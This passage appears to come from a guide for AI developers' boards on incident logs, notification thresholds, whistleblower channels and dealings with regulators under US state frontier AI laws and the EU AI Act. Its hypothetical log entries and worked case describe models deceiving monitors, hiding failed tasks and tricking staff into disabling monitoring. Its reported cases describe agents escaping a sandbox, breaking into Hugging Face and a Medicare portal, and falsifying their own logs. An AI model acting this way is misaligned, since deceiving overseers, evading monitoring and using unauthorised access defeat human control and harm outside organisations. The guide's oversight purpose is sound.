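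The period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The company need only suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. It updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

For general-purpose models, the AI Act requires a report "without undue delay". The two-day and five-day limits come from the Code, although the law firm BCLP describes them as the Act's own. A company that has not signed the Code would still be unwise to take much longer than a signatory. The Commission has published a reporting template based on the information the Code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. A company can fill in its standing details now, so that staff don't have to look them up during an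 emergency.

### What directors would miss if they saw only filed reports

A board could receive every report the company files and learn almost nothing about its incidents. According to Mission Local, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that none of the frontier companies had met SB 53's thresholds for incident reports when the law passed. A year with no filings could be free of trouble, or it could include a theft of weights and several escapes from test environments in which nobody was hurt.

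The filings are also brief. On the state forms, a company must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and must say whether the model was in internal use. It does not have to report when staff first saw a warning or why a control failed, which are the facts directors most need to prevent a repeat.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise the laws for making the duty to report depend on whether a model deceived the company or has become more dangerous, which the company often cannot tell until it investigates. They would make unexpected behaviour and security failures reportable in themselves. California's Office of Emergency Services takes a narrower view of its law's purpose, and told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving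 an AI company reportable".

The agency's view is defensible for a regulator with few staff, but a board oversees one company and has no reason to hear only what that regulator needs.

Directors won't learn what happened inside their own company from the states' public reports. California's first yearly summary is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029, all with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Directors might learn from these summaries how often the industry reports incidents.

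### The log of events not filed

The general counsel should keep a log of every event that someone seriously considered as a possible critical safety incident or serious incident and that the company did not report to at least one of the four authorities. The log should also include any event in which a model got past a control, an outsider gained access to the weights, or a model entered another organisation's systems without permission, even if nobody considered filing at the time.

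Each entry needs:

1. when the event happened, when staff first saw a sign of it, and when they understood it;
2. what happened and who was affected;
3. each condition of the relevant definitions, marked "met", "not met" or "unknown", with the evidence;
4. the decision for each authority, and the reason;
5. the name of the person who decided, and of those consulted;
6. any dissent, in the dissenter's own words;
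7. whether the company told the affected people or organisations, and when;
8. the date or the new fact that would reopen the decision.

Three entries from an imaginary developer's log, shortened, might read:

| Event | Decision and reason | Decided by | Dissent | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January: a contractor copied part of an unreleased model's weights | Not filed with the states, because no one was injured. Filed with the AI Office on 15 January as a serious cybersecurity breach | General counsel | Head of security wanted to tell California voluntarily | Anyone else obtains the copy |
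| 20 January: a model gave its monitor a false account of its work | Not filed. The test was designed to elicit this | General counsel | None | The model does it in ordinary use |
| 2 February: a model hid a failed task from the employee reviewing it | Not filed. No material increase in catastrophic risk found | General counsel | A safety researcher saw a pattern with 20 January | Another case by 1 March |

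The log needs a separate answer for each authority because a theft like the contractor's copy can require a report in Brussels within five days and none in Sacramento. The other two entries are more informative when read together, since the model did much the same thing in ordinary work as it had in a test. The researcher's dissent would draw a director's attention to that similarity.

The general counsel decides whether to file, after hearing from the head of safety. Nobody whose own team ran the model should make the decision. Directors shouldn't make it either, because it is a legal judgement on a short deadline. But the committee's chair should see any close decision not to file before the deadline passes, while there is still time to ask outside counsel for a second opinion.

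Every three months, the committee should receive each entry that records a dissent, an affected outsider or an unresolved "unknown", along with a count of the other entries by type. It should also choose a few of those other entries to read in full, so that managers don't decide which unfiled events directors see.

Some lawyers will dislike the log because a plaintiff may quote it. Counsel can reduce this risk by limiting the log to facts, decisions and short reasons, and keeping detailed legal advice in a separate confidential opinion. Without a log, the company might be unable to show that it had considered filing.

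A log started after a serious incident would probably miss its early signs. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission thinks providers must track relevant information continuously, because these signs are scattered and easily lost by the time the provider knows of the incident.

### When directors should hear

The thresholds below build on the head of safety's duty to give notice within 24 hours. They are recommendations, and a company can adjust them to the number of events it sees.

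| Who hears | When | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Committee chair and chief executive, together | At once, by telephone, at any hour | Danger to life; a model outside the company's control; loss of weights; a model inside another organisation's systems; facts that may have started a filing deadline |
| Whole committee | Within a day | Everything above; a model getting past a control meant to contain or monitor it, outside a test of that control; a decision to continue or resume work after such an event |
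| Full board | Next regular meeting | Every filed or amended report; every event that went to the committee, with management's response |

"At once" should mean within an hour of a responsible officer learning the facts. The officer shouldn't wait for certainty or for the chief executive to approve the wording. If the alarm proves false, a second call can cancel it, and both calls will be in the log.

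The chair can call the full board sooner if the matter can't wait, for instance if the committee wants to delay a release. A director implicated in the incident should not receive notices about it or take part in the committee's review.

The decision to continue is on the list because an on-call engineer may make it alone and late at night. The engineer should have authority to stop a run without asking anyone, but continuing after a model has got past a control should require agreement from someone outside the team, who signs the log entry.

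An AI developer may run millions of tests, and if the reporting threshold is sensitive, the committee could receive several notices a day. Directors would soon stop reading them. Managers can combine similar events in one daily note, and after a few months the committee may decide, in writing, that one type of event can wait for the quarterly report. It's better to start with too many notices and cut back, because directors can only judge what to leave out once they have seen it.

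### A worked case: February 2027

Suppose a covered developer uses an unreleased model to maintain its own software. At 18:00 on Friday 5 February 2027, the safety team concludes that the model deceived staff in order to disable part of its monitoring. The head of research suspends the model, but nobody knows yet what it did while that monitoring was off.

If this is a critical safety incident, and the team first had enough facts for a reasonable belief at 18:00, the New York and Illinois filing deadlines are 18:00 on Monday 8 February, and California's is 20 February. The general counsel writes these deadlines on the log entry and asks whether anyone had the same facts earlier in the day.

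By 19:00 the chair and the chief executive have had a telephone call and a short note:

> At 18:00 we concluded that a model in internal use misled staff into switching off part of its monitoring. We have suspended it. We know of no injury and no access to anyone else's systems, but we do not know what it did during nine unmonitored hours. If the legal definition is met, New York and Illinois must have our report by 18:00 on Monday. The committee will meet at 10:00 tomorrow.

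On Saturday morning the committee receives a paper that takes the definition apart:

| Condition | Evidence so far | Management's view |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against the developer | It gave two engineers an explanation that its own working notes contradict | Met |
| It did so to subvert controls or monitoring | The engineers switched monitoring off because of the explanation | Probably met |
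| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The model was doing routine maintenance | Met |
| The manner demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The model could change training code; nine hours remain unexplained | Disputed |

The head of research thinks the last condition is not met, because the model had access to few systems. The head of safety disagrees, since the same behaviour in a model with wider access could be very dangerous. The paper gives both opinions. The committee does not vote on the legal question, but it asks who is examining the nine hours and whether the company uses any similar model.

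The general counsel decides to file. Three conditions are met or probably met and the last is uncertain, so reporting is the safer course. A covered developer can face a penalty for failing to report, and the laws make no exception for an honest misjudgement. Filing has relatively little downside, because state public-records laws exempt the report, although the agencies may share it with other authorities. The form requires the reasons the incident qualifies, so the company explains why the incident may qualify and states what it does not yet know.

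Directors then receive the following:

| Time | What happens | What directors receive |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 6 February, 18:00 | The 24-hour period would end now if staff had found danger to life on Friday evening | Committee: written confirmation that officers looked for such danger and found none |
| Monday 8 February, noon | The company files in New York and Illinois, and sends California the same account | Committee: copies of the reports and proof that each authority received them |
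| Tuesday 16 February, 10:00 | Investigators find that the model had done the same thing on 14 January | Chair: immediate call. Committee: a note by Wednesday morning |
| Thursday 18 February | The company files amended reports in all three states | Committee: old and new text, with every change marked and explained |
| Friday 19 February | The last working day before California's deadline | Committee: confirmation that California has the original and amended reports |
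| Thursday 25 February | The board's regular meeting | All directors: a full account, the reports, the disagreement and the repairs, with dates |

The company could have waited until 20 February to tell California. Filing everywhere on Monday is simpler, because officials in one state may see what the company told another and ask about the differences. The company can then use California's longer filing period to check the facts.

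An amendment alone may not be enough, because the newly discovered January deception could be a separate incident rather than part of the one already reported. If it is separate, a new 72-hour period began at 10:00 on Tuesday and will end at 10:00 on Friday 19 February. The company therefore describes the January event fully in Thursday's filing and asks the agencies to treat the filing as a new report as well if they consider the event a separate incident.

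All three states allow a developer to amend a report but do not require it. However, leaving a known material error uncorrected could breach the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The general counsel should therefore amend the report whenever a new fact would change a reader's understanding of the cause, the harm, the dates or the danger. The officer who approved the original report also approves the amendment, and the company keeps both versions. Staff also check whether the new fact makes any public statement untrue.

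The event probably isn't a serious incident under European rules, because as of Monday the company knows of no harm or serious breach. The log records that conclusion. If investigators found that the model had also copied its weights to an outside computer, the Code's five-day period would start when the company became aware of the copying, and the chair would receive another call.

If the general counsel had decided not to file, the chair would have received the log entry and the head of safety's dissent by noon on Monday, leaving six hours to seek another opinion.

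### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's staff had received warnings weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The dates in the table are from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and the table also shows what the thresholds above would have required. "Agents" are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew or did | Notice to directors under the proposed thresholds |
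|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents communicating unexpectedly and using the internet when they were not allowed to | Committee within a day |
| 27 June | Responders traced a monitoring alert to a cyber evaluation; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Committee within a day, including the decision to continue |
| 5 July | Responders found that an internal system was compromised at administrator level, and took it offline | Committee by 6 July |
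| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed | Committee within a day of the decision to resume |
| 19 July | Staff detected suspicious internal activity | Chair at once if it showed a model outside the company's control |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face, informed that company and began containment | Chair at once; committee by 21 July |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly | Full board at its next meeting |

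The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Under the proposed thresholds, the committee would have received at least three notices by then. No one can know whether directors would have stopped the evaluations, but they could have asked why work was resuming two days after responders found such a serious compromise.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. Hindsight makes such alerts look clearer than they were. Staff saw them weeks apart, and OpenAI's incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' communications in early July. A log would have shown the May, June and July events together.

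It is unclear when OpenAI's directors first heard about any of this. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on new controls and their effect. This shows that the committee was involved after the breach, but not whether it was involved before. Mission Local reported that the outside investigators, from METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how effectively the company had investigated and repaired the problem. Their work covered 26 June to 13 July, so it also left out the signs in May. A board in this position should commission its own review, without these limits, of who knew what and when.

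#### Whether California required a report

If the breach was a critical safety incident and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, California's deadline for reporting it was 4 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". His view deserves weight because his office receives the reports, but it does not bind a court.

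Nobody has reported a death or injury, so the argument concerns deception. Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether each condition was met. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI by bypassing its restrictions and using stolen answers, or might simply have used every available means to finish the task. They thought the hardest condition to satisfy was a material increase in catastrophic risk, because the financial harm was limited and there were no injuries. A regulator could reply that the models had carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. But it would still have to connect the breach to a materially greater risk of harm on the scale the definition requires.

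SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability, so KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exclusion when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

More facts also emerged after Snow spoke. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, no public account showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August the outside investigators reported that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. That finding bears directly on deception, though it doesn't prove that the definition was met. If OpenAI had decided in July that it need not file, the finding was a reason to reopen the decision and record the result.

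The Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cyberattacks involving a signatory's model. Counted from 20 July, that deadline would have been 25 July. Whether it applied depends on how serious the breach was under European rules, and on how those rules treat a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The log should record separate answers for California and the AI Office.

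### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia) and retrieved public and non-public data. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the data included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

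After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed past model activity and discovered the access. Its security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, according to government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff did not see it until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

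The event, as publicly reported, is hard to fit into the states' definition. No one was hurt, and the published accounts say an agent got around a government website's restrictions but do not allege that it deceived OpenAI. It is also unclear whether the access was serious enough for the European Code. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the event under any of the four regimes, and a board that received only filed reports might first have heard of it from the Australian prime minister.

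Under the proposed thresholds, access to another organisation's systems would have prompted a call to the committee's chair by 12 August and a notice to the committee by the next day. The log entry would have had a blank field for when the company told Services Australia. That field is useful even when the law requires no filing, because someone has to explain the delay if it is blank.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before giving notice, but had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI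 has introduced new measures, including immediate notice to affected parties and regular updates.

Kwon's original reason had some merit, since an early warning can be wrong and the company was searching a huge number of records. It has since notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. But only a system's owner can fix a weakness in it, and the owner needs to learn of the weakness before it needs a complete account. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its models' involvement on the day it made the connection, so it was able to give notice while still investigating.

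A company should set its own deadline for telling affected organisations, separate from any legal filing. A workable rule is to notify them within 72 hours of confirming unauthorised access, starting with governments, hospitals and operators of critical infrastructure. A longer delay would need the committee chair's written agreement and a logged reason. The notice should go to a named security contact, and staff should telephone if nobody acknowledges it within a day. Counted from 12 August, this rule would have required notice by 15 August and, if nobody had acknowledged it, a telephone call by the 16th.

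## Reporting on employee disclosures

If managers leave a problem out of their reports, directors can still learn of it from an employee who knows the facts and has a safe way to report them. Before the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had no channel for employees' safety complaints to reach the board. California and Illinois require covered developers to provide one.

### What the two laws require

The California Legislature put its rule in section 1107.1(e) of the state's Labor Code. The Illinois General Assembly copied it almost word for word into section 20(e) of its Act. Under both:

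1. A covered employee can report anonymously to the company if the employee believes in good faith that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the state's frontier AI law.
2. The company sends that person a monthly update on its investigation and on what it has done in response.
3. At least once a quarter, the company shares "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors.
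4. If a covered employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the duty to share does not apply to the accused person.

New York has no matching rule. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amendment that produced the final law, does not require an anonymous channel, ban retaliation or require companies to share disclosures with directors. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that an earlier version had a section protecting employees, including contractors. A company with staff in New York should still let them use the same channel, since their warnings are just as useful.

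The fines for ignoring the sharing duty are small or uncertain. California's $1 million penalty applies to a different chapter of the law, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the maximum fine for violating the state's whistleblower protections at $10,000. Illinois can penalise a developer that fails to "transmit a compliant document" under its Act, and the attorney general might argue that this includes the quarterly report. A missed quarterly report would matter more in a Caremark suit, because the omission is easy to prove and directors could hardly claim that the duty did not concern them.

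### Whether a summary is enough

Suppose the general counsel gives directors a page stating that the company received three reports about testing and has closed two. It is unclear whether this counts as sharing "the disclosures and responses".

A company that gives its board summaries of employee disclosures could argue that it has met its duty, because neither the Illinois law nor California's SB 53 requires the full text. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois duty as one to provide "quarterly disclosure summaries", and LawAI describes California's as quarterly updates to the board. Full text also makes it easier for a reader to recognise the author. The drafting history adds a little support. California's *SB 1047*, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have made developers share "each disclosure and response", and SB 53 dropped the word "each".

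The argument against a summary is stronger. Both legislatures asked for summaries elsewhere in the same laws, such as summaries of internal-use assessments, so they could have asked for one here. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to carry out its purposes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says whistleblowers are often "the last line of defense" when a company puts growth or profit before public welfare. If managers at such a company could summarize the warning, directors might never see what made it serious. The missing "each" is weak evidence for allowing a summary, because "the disclosures" ordinarily means all of them.

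The safer practice is to give directors a one-page overview followed by the text of every disclosure and response, with only details that could identify the reporter removed.

### Whether delivery to a committee is enough

A company might send the disclosures only to its safety committee. Boards ordinarily work through committees, the committee's members are directors, and having fewer readers lowers the risk of a leak.

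But the exception for accused people suggests that the duty is owed to every director individually, because it lifts the duty "with respect to that officer or director". If sharing with any three directors were enough, the company could choose three whom nobody had accused and would hardly need the exception. Delaware law lets a board delegate its work to a committee, but that does not change who must receive information under a California or Illinois statute.

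The company should therefore send the report to every director whom the exception does not cover and keep proof of delivery. The committee can still do the detailed review. The same reasoning applies to officers. Neither law defines that term, so the company should list the recipients by title and include at least everyone the board appoints as an officer.

### Who can use the channel

LawAI finds it unclear which staff count as responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents and are therefore covered employees. A broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, since theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risk.

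Contractors are outside the definition, although they often do red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safety evaluations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists their removal among the changes lawmakers made to address opposition to the bill. Because the omission was deliberate, a court is unlikely to reverse it. However, a long-term contractor who works full-time for one developer might argue that they are really an employee.

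The company should open the channel to all staff and contractors. It cannot check whether an anonymous reporter is a covered employee without asking about their job, and the answer could reveal the person's identity. If the company limited the channel to covered employees, it would have to guess which messages the law requires it to share.

A wider channel will attract complaints about pay and office disputes. The case manager can pass those to human resources and give directors only a count. A more serious problem is that contractors may assume the law protects them as it protects covered employees. Both states require the company to notify covered employees of their rights, and the company can add a plain statement of what protection everyone else has. It should also promise contractors that it will not end their work because of a good-faith report, and write the same promise into its contracts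 with the firms that supply them.

Even covered employees are not fully protected. They need only good faith to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they had "reasonable cause to believe" what they reported. An honest employee who misreads a test result could therefore be entitled to use the channel but not be protected from retaliation. The company can close this gap by forbidding retaliation for any report made in good faith.

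Illinois protects even employees who fall outside its definition of covered employee. Any employee may report a violation of the Act in good faith, and the state's Whistleblower Act also protects an employee who tells a board member about illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger. Directors may therefore receive complaints directly. They should send them to the committee's chair, or to the chair's alternate if the complaint names the chair, without first asking the chief executive about them.

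### What the quarterly report should contain

The overview should describe each open case and each case closed during the quarter. For an imaginary developer at the end of March 2027, two entries might read:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Received | January | March |
| Subject | Staff began extensive internal use of a model before a required cyber test | A manager told researchers to leave a failed test out of a release paper |
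| Seriousness | High: possible breach of the safety framework | High: directors may have received a misleading paper |
| Investigation | Open; records confirm that the test was late | Open; outside counsel has begun interviews |
| Monthly updates to the reporter | Two due; one sent on time, one nine days late | None due yet |
| Action taken | Test completed; internal use now requires a signed result | Committee has asked for the full test results |
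| Age | 61 to 90 days | Under 30 days |
| Signs of retaliation | None found | One researcher lost access to test data; counsel is reviewing why |

The text of each disclosure and the company's responses, including the monthly updates, follow. Directors can then see whether the reporter in Case B described something more serious than the overview suggests.

Someone outside the team concerned should rate how serious each case is. A case should be rated high if it suggests danger to life, a breach of the law or the framework, or an attempt to mislead directors. The chair should hear about such a case at once. Any case open for more than 90 days needs an explanation and an expected closing date.

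A disclosure may also start the 72-hour filing period in New York and Illinois, so someone has to read new disclosures every day, including weekends.

Retaliation is hard to detect when nobody knows who made the report. Outside counsel can examine dismissals, pay cuts, transfers and loss of access among everyone who could have known the reported facts. The company also needs a dated record of its reason for each of these decisions. In California, once an employee shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to one of these decisions, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway.

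### Protecting the reporter's identity

Removing an employee's name from a disclosure does little to hide their identity if only a few people knew the facts. Suppose four people attended the meeting at which a head of research cancelled a test. A disclosure that quotes the meeting narrows the possible authors to those four, and the head of research may recognise one of the author's favourite phrases. The head of research may also be one of the officers to whom the company must legally send the disclosure.

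The case manager should handle such a disclosure as follows:

1. Ask the reporter, through the channel, how many people know the facts and which details would reveal the source.
2. Prepare a version for officers and directors that leaves out those details but keeps the allegation and the evidence for it. Show it to the reporter before anyone else sees it.
3. Give months and age bands in place of exact dates, as in the table above.
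4. Request records for several projects, so that the investigation does not point to the one meeting.
5. If the shared version has to omit something important, let an unaccused independent director read the original at outside counsel's office.

SB 53 expressly allows a company to redact documents it publishes, but has no similar permission for employee disclosures it shares with directors. The best justification for redacting those disclosures is that the provision covering them also promises anonymity. Anonymity does not justify removing a passage merely because it embarrasses management, so the case manager should record why each deletion was necessary.

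To provide the monthly update, the company must be able to reply to an anonymous reporter, which a locked box or one-way telephone line does not allow. An outside provider can run a mailbox that the reporter opens with a code, on systems the company does not control. The company should also forbid everyone, including directors, from searching access logs to identify the reporter or using a language model to match the writing to an employee.

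### Complaints about the chief executive or the committee's chair

Under the exception for accused officers and directors, the company does not have to share a complaint with the person accused, but it still may. A general counsel could give the chief executive a complaint about the chief executive without violating that provision. The company's own policy has to prevent this, and the reporting channel should route complaints automatically so that no employee can choose who reads them.

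| Person accused | Who receives the complaint and directs the investigation |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | Committee chair, with outside counsel whom the committee has chosen |
| General counsel or legal staff | Committee chair, with the same outside counsel |
| Committee chair | Another independent director, whom the board has named in advance |
| Every committee member | An independent director outside the committee, also named in advance |
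| Anyone else | General counsel, under the committee's supervision |

The general counsel should not handle a complaint about the chief executive, who can usually influence the general counsel's pay and career. Such a complaint must also be exempt from the usual rule that officers give serious news to the chief executive and the chair at the same time. The investigator eventually has to put the allegations to the accused, but should first preserve the records and consider whether the questions will reveal who made the complaint.

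Read literally, the exception could let one unfounded complaint against a director cut that director off from all employee disclosures, including those about other people. The company should withhold only the case that accuses the director. Restricted cases also need their own file and numbering. If the chief executive's copy skipped from case 6 to case 8, the chief executive would know that someone had made an accusation.

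California's 2024 bill had a wider exclusion, which covered anyone whose "acts or omissions" a disclosure implicated. SB 53 excludes a person only if a covered employee has alleged wrongdoing by that person. Suppose a disclosure says that somebody cancelled a test, and investigators suspect the chief executive. The chief executive is still entitled to the quarterly report on the disclosure until a covered employee makes that accusation. The investigator can ask the employee who made the disclosure who gave the order, and the answer may bring the case within the exception. If it doesn't, the investigator should secure the evidence before the quarterly report goes out.

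### A quarter with no reports

A quarter without disclosures may mean that staff have no serious concerns, or that managers resolve such concerns before anyone needs the disclosure channel. It may also mean that staff have never heard of the channel or don't trust it.

One quarter without a report is weak evidence either way. Suppose a company has 100 eligible staff, each with an independent 2% chance of making a report in a given year. It would expect two reports a year. About 60% of quarters would have none, but the chance of two full years without a report would be only about 2%. The 2% reporting rate is an assumption, but the calculation shows why directors should look at the total over several quarters.

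Directors should receive a report even when there are no new disclosures, both because older cases may have new responses and because the committee needs the results of these checks:

| Check | Suggests good conditions | Suggests an unused channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly notice of rights | Nearly all staff have acknowledged it | Many have not, or new staff never received it |
| Test message from internal audit | The case manager replies on time and cannot identify the sender | The reply is late, or the sender's identity leaks |
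| Anonymous staff survey | Staff know the channel and would use it | Staff know of dangers they did not report |
| Dissents in the incident log and release papers | Staff disagree openly and managers answer them | The records show no disagreement even over difficult decisions |
| Interviews with departing staff | They describe concerns that managers dealt with | They describe serious concerns they kept to themselves |
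| Known complaints to regulators or journalists | None | Staff went outside the company first |

The survey and the interviews are the most useful, because they can uncover concerns that employees chose not to report. The test message shows only that the channel works. California's law lets a company either post the notice at work or send it to each covered employee every year and obtain an acknowledgement. A company that sends the notice can tell the committee how many employees acknowledged it.

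From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must produce a yearly report on the covered-employee reports that the office has reviewed. Like the state's incident summaries, it will not show a board which reports came from its own company.

If the checks suggest that staff distrust the channel, the committee's chair can meet staff without managers present and ask why. The company can also tell staff how it resolved past cases, without identifying anyone. Reports may then increase. Directors should not treat the first increase as proof that safety has worsened, or let managers set a target for reducing the number of reports.

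## Reporting on dealings with regulators, including the EU AI Office

Blue Bell's directors heard about one regulator's favourable report but did not discuss the listeria that another regulator had found. A covered developer can avoid this by deciding in advance which letters from regulators go to directors, so that managers don't pass on only the favourable ones.

Most of what a developer sends to regulators is routine, meaning that it follows a known schedule and no authority has questioned it. Managers can handle these filings and confirm each quarter that they made them. Once an authority asks a question, raises an objection or proposes a measure, the company needs a rule for deciding whether directors should read the authority's letter.

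### Routine filings with the states

| Filing | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the state's office agrees to | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the developer specifies; the Agency's agreement may be necessary |
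| Disclosure statement | Not required | Renewed every two years, or sooner if the facts change | Renewed every year, or sooner if the facts change |
| Fee | None | A share of the cost of running the law | A share of that cost, plus any shortfall from earlier years |

A developer that wants to send its internal-use summaries twice a year can do so in California by telling the state. In New York, the amendment from the New York State Senate (2026) requires the office's agreement. Under the engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly, the developer specifies the schedule and communicates it in writing, "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", but it is unclear whether the Agency must agree to the schedule or only to the updates. The safe course is to file every three months in New York and Illinois until each state has consented in writing to a different schedule.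 Most companies will find it easier to send all three states the same text on the same day.

The laws require a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that made no assessment in a quarter has nothing to summarise. But its safety framework must cover this risk, and an authority could reasonably ask why nobody assessed it. The company should file a short explanation and show it to the committee.

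New York and Illinois exempt these summaries from their public-records laws. New York's exemption cites section 1421 of the law, but the duty to file is in section 1422, so the company should mark each summary as confidential and state which exemption it relies on. New York's office may pass summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Managers should therefore write every summary assuming that the lawyers who can sue the company will read it.

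The disclosure statement is simpler, but a developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current one. A company already operating in either state needs a statement on file by 1 January 2027, and directors should ask in December 2026 whether it is ready. Both states will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so outsiders can tell if a developer has not.

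A private company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. Going public would therefore change what the statement contains and probably require an early renewal. Counsel would also have to decide whether someone with most of the votes but a smaller financial stake counts as a 50% owner.

Neither state's text sets the fee. A developer that pays late can owe a penalty equal to the unpaid sum, on top of the sum itself. New York's office may also add reporting duties by regulation, such as providing further information after an incident or submitting copies of safety frameworks. Both states let the authority decide the form of the disclosure statement. The general counsel should check each authority's website for new rules and forms before every filing, and give the committee a dated list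 of them each quarter.

### What a developer sends to the AI Office

Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will reach it. A company may know this from its training plan, so the duty can begin before the model exists and months before release. The provider can argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The committee should see any such argument before the company sends it, because the company would be asking to avoid the Act's strictest duties.

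Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to send more, and to send it sooner:

| Occasion | Every provider of a model with systemic risk | Signatories of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or changing the safety framework | Must be able to show how it manages systemic risk | Send the full text within five business days of confirming it |
| Releasing a model in the EU | Keeps technical documentation and supplies it on request | Send a Model Report by the time of release |
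| Learning something new about a released model | Keeps the documentation up to date | Send an updated Model Report within five business days of confirming it |
| Serious incident | Reports without undue delay | Follow the Code's fixed time limits |

A signatory may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report at once and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The committee should know when the company uses the extension, since a model would then be on the market before the AI Office had the full case for its safety.

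A company that has not signed still has all the duties in the middle column and must show that its own methods are adequate. It should expect more questions, because the AI Office will not already have a framework or Model Report from the company.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there, who deals with the AI Office on its behalf. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Directors should see any warning from the representative about a possible breach, as they would see one from a regulator.

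### What the Commission can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the main powers, which usually follow one another in this order:

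1. Requesting information. The Commission must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.
2. Evaluating the model. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts.
3. Requiring measures. It can tell the provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk, and in serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
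4. Imposing a fine. Under the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 101*, this can follow an intentional or negligent breach or a failure to provide requested information properly.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can demand source code, model weights and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. The head of security should plan for this now, because giving outsiders unlogged access to model weights conflicts with most security policies.

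The Commission can keep a model off the European market before it opens formal proceedings if a breach appears likely on first examination and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. For a company with one main product, that could cost more than a fine. Directors who wait for formal proceedings before reading the company's correspondence with the Commission could be too late to influence the outcome.

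Once the Commission sends preliminary findings, a company may have as little as 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. A board that meets quarterly might not meet in that time, so the committee should meet within a week of receiving the findings. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but each information request restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. The company should keep its correspondence and the evidence behind it for at least ten years.

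### Enforcement since August 2026

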